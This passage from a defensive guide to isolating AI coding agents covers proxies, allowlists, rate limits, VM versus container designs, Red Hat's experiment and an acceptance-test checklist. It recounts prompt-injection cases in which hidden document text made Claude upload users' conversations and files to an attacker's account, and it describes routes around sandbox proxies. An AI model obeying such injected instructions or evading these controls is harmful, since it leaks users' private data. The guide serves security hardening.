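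Some systems give the guest a weaker credential that works only for the session. Pluto Security found one in the environment variables of Anthropic's Managed Agents, where it served as a login to the proxy. It identified the session, listed the hosts that the session could contact and, according to its timestamps, was valid for four hours. Anthropic gives each Cowork VM a token with reduced rights and can cancel it without logging the user out. Cloudflare notes that a sandbox can also prove its identity to a service to get a short-lived key, but many services don't support this.

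### How data left through Anthropic's own API

An allowlist controls which services can receive data, but not which accounts on those services. If an allowed service accepts uploads, an attacker can have the agent use the attacker's key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allows the upload because the address is approved.

*Claude Pirate*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates this with Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for later use with Claude. The attack used claude.ai's code-running feature, whose default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed `api.anthropic.com`. Rehberger wrote a document containing hidden instructions and an API key for his own account. When a user asked Claude to summarise it, Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. The API accepted up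 to 30 MB per file. Claude often refused the instructions, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked reliably.

He reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. On 30 October Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a process mistake. The problem was still not fixed when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same attack working from Cowork's VM. A Word document with nearly invisible text made Claude upload a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers, and Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

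Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy inside Cowork's VM that checks requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests carrying the VM's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from other addresses. In October, Rehberger had proposed nearly the same fix, limiting the sandbox to contacting the logged-in user's account. An attacker with root access inside the VM, which the SharedRoot researchers obtained in July, could probably bypass the proxy.

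Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function the service offers at that address. SideKernel's network switch leaves `api.anthropic.com` open, so its protection against this leak depends on whether the host proxy replaces or rejects a key the guest supplies.

### Narrower rules and what they break

A proxy that replaces the credentials on every request limits the agent to one account, so uploads go to the user's account even if the guest supplied an attacker's key. The proxy has to remove every kind of credential the service accepts, since some services read keys from more than one header. Limiting the agent to one account breaks work that needs a second one, such as testing an application with its own API key. An attacker can also still publish data through the user's account, as the s1ngularity script did when it created public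 repositories on its victims' GitHub accounts.

The proxy can prevent that by allowing only certain web addresses, such as those of a single repository. The agent then can't create a repository or post to someone else's. But many projects download parts of their code from other GitHub repositories, and each needs its own rule. GitHub also has an API that uses the same address for reading and writing, so a rule based on addresses can't allow one and block the other. The GitHub command-line tool uses this API for many of its functions.

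Another option is to restrict a web request's method, which indicates whether the request mainly fetches or sends data. Cloudflare shows a rule that allows only GET, the usual method for fetching. The rule is too strict for most coding agents, because Git also uses POST, the usual method for sending, to download a repository over HTTPS, and model requests use POST too. A GET request can also carry data in its address, so the rule doesn't reliably prevent a leak to a service where an attacker can read the requests.

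OpenShell's default policy separates reading from writing more carefully, allowing downloads from GitHub but blocking uploads. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the agent's push therefore fails even though the user has supplied a token. Claude reports an error, and the user has to check OpenShell's logs to learn that the policy caused it. Developers who get unexplained errors like this may allow everything, so the proxy should return a message naming the rule that blocked the request.

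For packages, the operator can run a read-only mirror, a server that holds copies of packages and accepts no uploads. The agent can install from the mirror but can't publish to the public registry. Packages that download files from elsewhere during installation will fail to install, and new versions may arrive late. Someone also has to maintain the mirror, which makes it more practical for a company than for a single developer.

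Installing packages before the agent starts work, and closing the network in between, avoids some of these problems. In Cloudflare's example, the sandbox can contact GitHub and npm while it clones the project and installs packages. Then a new rule blocks all web requests. The example clones the project first, so a malicious installation script could still send private code to GitHub. It would be safer to install packages from the project's dependency list alone and copy in the source code after closing the network, but this doesn't work for projects whose installation needs the source. If the agent later needs another package, the operator has to reopen the network or start over. Blocking all web requests also prevents an agent that runs inside the sandbox from contacting its model.

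### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. Without one, an agent could send a 200 MB private repository in seven uploads to the Files API. At 1 MB an hour, the same transfer would take 200 hours, or more than eight days, which gives the operator time to notice and stop it.

The limit doesn't protect a 100-character key, because the key fits in the first request. Nor does it protect a link that opens a larger file. Willison describes a weakness involving Microsoft's OneDrive, which can create download links that need no login. An attacker who gets an agent to leak such a link can download the whole file from Microsoft without going through the sandbox's proxy.

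An attacker could also pick out the most valuable 2 MB of source code and send it in two hours. If 20 sandboxes hold the same repository and each has its own allowance, they could together send all of it in ten hours, so a single limit should cover them all.

A low data limit is impractical for the model's API because an agent typically sends the whole conversation with each request. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 KB of text, so a limit of 1 MB an hour would allow only two such requests an hour. The operator needs a much higher limit for this API, which makes it important to restrict the API to the user's account. Rate limits work best for services that should receive very little data, where a sudden increase in traffic is a useful warning.

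### Keeping the data out

Every rule that lets an agent do useful work also leaves some way to send data out. The surest protection is to keep the data out of the sandbox, because an attacker there can't send data that isn't in it. An agent that fixes a sorting function needs only a few made-up records instead of a copy of the customer database. If its tests need a cloud service, they can use a separate test account with no access to production.

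Project folders often contain secrets. Anthropic's guide warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. Git history can also expose them, because a deleted password remains in old commits. A shallow clone contains only recent commits, but the agent then can't search older changes to find out when a bug appeared.

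Made-up data won't reproduce every bug. If a bug appears only with real customer records, the developer may have to run the test outside the sandbox and give the agent only the relevant part of the error message. The agent also has to read the source code it is changing. If a leak of that code would be unacceptable, the operator should restrict the sandbox's network access to the model's API and push the finished work from the host.

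### Running the whole agent inside, or only its commands

The agent loop is the program that sends requests to the model and carries out the model's instructions. If the loop runs in the sandbox, the conversation history and the agent's saved memory are there too, and so is the model's API key unless a proxy adds it to requests. Running the loop outside and sending only commands into the sandbox keeps all of these out. The sandbox then doesn't need a connection to the model, so the operator can cut off its network completely.

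Anthropic has used both arrangements in Cowork. At first the agent loop ran inside the VM, so no program outside had the authority to let a command skip the sandbox. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the commands still run in the VM.

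That judgement holds only if everything risky runs in the VM. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which uses operating-system restrictions instead of a VM, covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. A sandbox setting that stops commands from reading an SSH key therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

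The loop can also run a command outside the sandbox. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it without restrictions. The user or a classifier decides, depending on the settings, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. Strict mode turns these retries off. The sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the developer changes another setting.

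The loop can also run in the model provider's cloud. Red Hat tested a version of Anthropic's Managed Agents in which a worker inside an OpenShell sandbox collects tasks from Anthropic, runs them and sends back the results. The sandbox receives a key for collecting tasks but never the customer's API key. If the agent has to fix a file, the model needs to read it, so the file's contents go to Anthropic, as with any cloud model. Red Hat's statement that only "sanitized results" return to Anthropic therefore understates what Anthropic receives.

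For a developer using a ready-made agent, running the whole agent in a VM is safer, with a proxy outside the VM adding the model key. All the agent's tools are then behind the same boundary, so the developer doesn't have to check which of them run elsewhere. Anthropic's documentation recommends this for anyone who wants everything behind one boundary. Running only the commands in the VM is better for a team that builds its own agent and can make every tool for files and web pages work through the VM. This keeps the conversation and the model key away from guest root and lets the team shut off the VM's network while the agent is still working.

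## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

A sandbox can run for months with an open route to the internet or a shared folder that exposes too much, because ordinary work rarely reveals either mistake. An operator can find these mistakes beforehand by attacking the sandbox with harmless files and messages. In July 2026, Red Hat published a test like this of a VM and a network proxy, first separately and then together.

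### Red Hat's experiment

Red Hat sells OpenShift, a version of Kubernetes, and offers Kata VMs as part of it. Red Hat argued that neither a VM nor a policy proxy covers all the risks of a coding agent. To test this, it set up three pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, on one cluster. All three used the same container image, agent (OpenCode) and model (Gemma4-31b). The first ran in a Kata VM with no network filter. The second ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, with a policy that allowed connections only to the model. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata VM.

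The first attack imitated a prompt injection. Red Hat wrote a patch whose commit message contained an instruction for the reviewing agent to send its environment variables, which often include keys, to a supposed compliance dashboard. Red Hat then ran the command directly in each pod, without a model, assuming that a model will sometimes obey. This tests the network controls more strictly but doesn't measure how often an agent would follow the instruction. A separate pod, acting as the attacker's server, received all the variables from the Kata pod and nothing from the other two, where OpenShell's proxy blocked the connection.

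The second attack was a live Copy Fail exploit. The container image included a text file containing the word INTACT, and the exploit tried to overwrite the word's first four letters in the page cache. Red Hat then started a fresh pod from the same image on the same machine and read the file. With OpenShell alone, the word was altered in the fresh pod, even though all of OpenShell's protections were on. In both Kata pods, the file was unchanged. The VM alone protected the host but let the data leak, OpenShell alone prevented the leak but did not protect the host, and only the combination stopped both attacks.

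Red Hat labels the OpenShell result "host compromised", but the marker file shows only that one container could change what another one reads. In a second article, published in May, Im describes how an attacker can get from there to root on a Kubernetes host, though Red Hat did not reproduce that step.

Red Hat says OpenShell could not have blocked the AF_ALG sockets used by Copy Fail without breaking encryption libraries, but Docker now blocks these sockets by default. A similar block in OpenShell would probably have stopped the Copy Fail exploit, though not Dirty Frag.

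### How OpenShell works

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the design before version 0.1. A central program, the gateway, stores policies and credentials outside the sandboxes. Inside each sandbox, a supervisor fetches the policy and then launches the agent as a restricted process. The Linux feature Landlock limits the agent to files in the listed folders, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls.

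The agent's network namespace connects only to OpenShell's proxy. When a program opens a connection, the proxy uses the kernel to identify the program's file, then refuses the connection unless a policy rule allows that file, destination and port. It also records a hash of each program's file when the program first connects, and blocks the program if the file later changes. The proxy decrypts traffic using a certificate authority created for that one sandbox.

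NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes two defaults that are easy to misread. A rule that names only a program, host and port lets that program send anything there. Rules about individual web requests start in "audit" mode, in which the proxy logs a forbidden request but still forwards it. A rule against uploads therefore doesn't block them until the operator switches it to "enforce".

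An agent can also request more access. When the proxy refuses a connection, it reports which rule is missing, and the agent can propose one for a person outside the sandbox to approve. Red Hat describes an optional automatic mode for low-risk requests, in which a separate check determines whether the new rule would, for example, open a cloud metadata address or give a program credentials for a new destination.

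On Kubernetes, the supervisor needs broad privileges to set this up. NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* lists `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN` among the capabilities the agent's container receives. The supervisor drops its privileges before starting the agent, but an attacker who took over the supervisor would have them. User namespaces would limit those capabilities to the container, but OpenShell leaves user namespaces off by default.

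### The attack Red Hat did not try

Red Hat ran the two attacks separately and cleared the host's page cache between tests. A capable attacker would combine them, using a kernel flaw to take over the guest and then sending the data out.

In the combined pod, the agent and OpenShell's supervisor shared the guest's kernel because Kata runs both inside the same VM. An attacker with root in that guest could stop the proxy or use the VM's network card directly. Stolen data would then probably have crossed the cluster's network unfiltered, as the Kata pod's traffic did, because both pods had the same network outside the VM. Red Hat acknowledges that a kernel attack could corrupt OpenShell's proxy and supervisor, but only when discussing OpenShell without a VM.

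The experiment could not have revealed the problem, because the Copy Fail exploit failed in both Kata pods. Red Hat attributes this to virtio-fs, which supplies the container's files from the host and left the exploit nothing to overwrite. The experiment therefore did not test the separate kernel. An attacker might take over a Kata guest another way. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-24834* describes an earlier flaw that let a container without full privileges alter the guest's system files until the VM restarted.

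The test's policy was also too strict for most coding agents to work under, because it left no way to clone a project or install a package. The attack was crude: it sent the data openly to a server that was not on the list. Red Hat was testing a product it sells alongside one it helps develop, though it published its scripts so that others can repeat the work. The results are good evidence that a VM and a proxy protect against different attacks, but they don't show that the combination holds against an attacker with root inside the VM.

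NVIDIA has since changed the design. The company lists new isolation mechanisms in version 0.1, and wrote in October that the supervisor "runs completely separate to the sandbox" (NVIDIA, 2026). This closes the gap only if the supervisor also has a separate kernel.

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry, a monitor for data centres with the right hardware. It runs on a separate network processor between the agent and its model and can stop the agent. Most operators can get the protection they need from a firewall or proxy outside the VM. *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* outlines one NVIDIA design that starts with a VM for each user, a network that refuses connections by default and central logging, then adds OpenShell inside the VM.

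### An acceptance test that starts from guest root

An acceptance test should assume that the attacker already controls the guest. The operator can simulate this without an exploit by opening a root shell in the guest, turning off any firewall or proxy there and removing the proxy settings. If the agent works in a container inside the VM, the shell has to be in the VM but outside that container.

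A plain container has no equivalent, because an attacker who controls its kernel controls the host. Its operator can run the checks as root in the container, but a kernel flaw could still invalidate every passed check. Running a known exploit in a separate lab is a harder test. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), by an operator of the GNOME project's build machines, describes a weekend spent running Copy Fail against a copy of their rootless containers, where the kernel blocked the privilege escalation.

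Before each network check, the operator should send a message to the test server from a machine that is allowed to reach it. Otherwise, the log may be empty only because the server is broken. Sending a different random string over each route shows which route leaked.

| What to check | Test from guest root | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's files | Put a marker file on the host outside the shared folder. Search all mounted folders for it, and try to open it through a link in the shared folder | The guest can't find or open the file | The share is too wide or the host follows links, so private files are exposed |
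| Other sandboxes | Start two from the same image. Change a marker file in one and read it in the other, then try to connect to a test server there | The other file is unchanged and the server receives nothing | A hostile agent can reach another agent's files or services |
| Direct internet routes | Contact a test server by its numeric address, using TCP and UDP over both IPv4 and IPv6 | Nothing arrives | The guest can bypass the proxy and send out any file it can read |
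| DNS | Look up a random name in a domain whose name server the operator runs | No query arrives | The guest can leak data through lookups |
| Metadata and internal addresses | Request 169.254.169.254 and a test server on the local network, directly and through the proxy | No reply, and a refusal in the proxy's log | The agent may gain cloud permissions or attack internal machines |
| Stored keys | Give the proxy a fake key, use it once, then search the guest's disks, environment variables and memory | The guest holds only a placeholder | Guest root can copy the real keys |
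| Allowed services | Upload a harmless file to an allowed service with a second test account's key | The proxy rejects the upload or replaces the key | An attacker can have files sent to their own account |

Linux creates a random identifier each time it boots, readable at `/proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id`, which can help show whether two sandboxes share a kernel. Containers on one kernel show the same identifier, while separate VMs normally show different ones, unless both started from the same snapshot. Changing a marker file in one sandbox and finding it unchanged in the other doesn't prove that they have separate kernels, because ordinary changes stay inside one container even when it shares a kernel with others.

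The operator should check for DNS queries in the name server's log, because the guest may report a failed lookup after the query has already left. The operator should then repeat the check by asking the proxy for an unlisted name. The proxy should refuse the request before looking the name up, as OpenShell does. A laptop has no metadata service, so getting no reply from 169.254.169.254 proves little there, and the refusal in the proxy's log is better evidence.

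The check for the fake key needs a second part, in which the guest sends the placeholder to a test server that the policy temporarily allows. The server should receive the placeholder, not the fake key. OpenShell's older design would probably fail the memory search, because the supervisor received credentials inside the sandbox. Finally, the operator should stop the outside proxy and confirm that all the guest's connections fail.

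Passing every check shows that these routes were closed on the day of the test, but it can't rule out a flaw that nobody has found yet. On 7 August 2026, two weeks after Red Hat published its results, OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) recorded a flaw in Kata that let root in the guest become root on the host through virtio-fs, the component Red Hat had credited with stopping Copy Fail. The flaw affects only one of Kata's configurations, so Red Hat's pods may not have been vulnerable. On a vulnerable machine, a marker-file test would have passed the day before the flaw was recorded, even though anyone who knew of the flaw could have taken over the host. The operator should therefore keep valuable data out of the sandbox even if every check passes.

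### Updates, logs and disposal

The operator should rerun the checks after every update to the sandbox software, the proxy or either kernel, and after every change to the network policy. For example, OpenShell's move of its supervisor could change the results for direct routes and stored keys. A script makes this practical. The script is also worth running on a schedule, because a failed check puts every session since the last pass in doubt, which could mean a month of work if the checks are monthly.

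The guest's kernel has to be patched separately from the host's. Many microVMs boot a kernel file stored on the host, so installing updates inside the guest leaves the old kernel running. The operator has to install a new guest image, update its stored hash, restart every sandbox and run `uname -r` inside to confirm the kernel version. A patched guest kernel makes it harder for an agent without root to gain it. The VM software also needs updates. For example, Kata fixed the August flaw in version 3.31.0.

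The outside proxy should log the time, sandbox, destination, amount of data and decision for each request, and store the log where the guest can't change it. It should leave out keys and the contents of requests, since they would make the log worth stealing. Reviewers should check refused requests first, particularly when a test run suddenly tries to contact an unknown server. OpenShell writes its events in OCSF, a format that common security-monitoring products can read. Its supervisor sends them to the gateway, so an attacker who takes over the guest could falsify later entries but would have trouble removing those already sent.

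Destroying the sandbox after each task removes any backdoor left in the guest. In OpenShell, it also cancels the extra network destinations that someone approved during the session, which otherwise survive a restart. The developer has to save the finished patch first, and the next task starts more slowly because it has to reinstall its packages. Changes to a shared folder or a GitHub repository remain, so they still need review.

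If a check fails, the operator should cut off the sandbox's network at the host and then revoke its tokens with the services that issued them, since deleting them from the proxy doesn't disable stolen copies. After a failed key check, the operator should revoke every key the proxy held for that sandbox. If the guest could read the host's files, the operator should also revoke the SSH keys and passwords in the exposed folders. The operator should issue replacements only after the check passes again.
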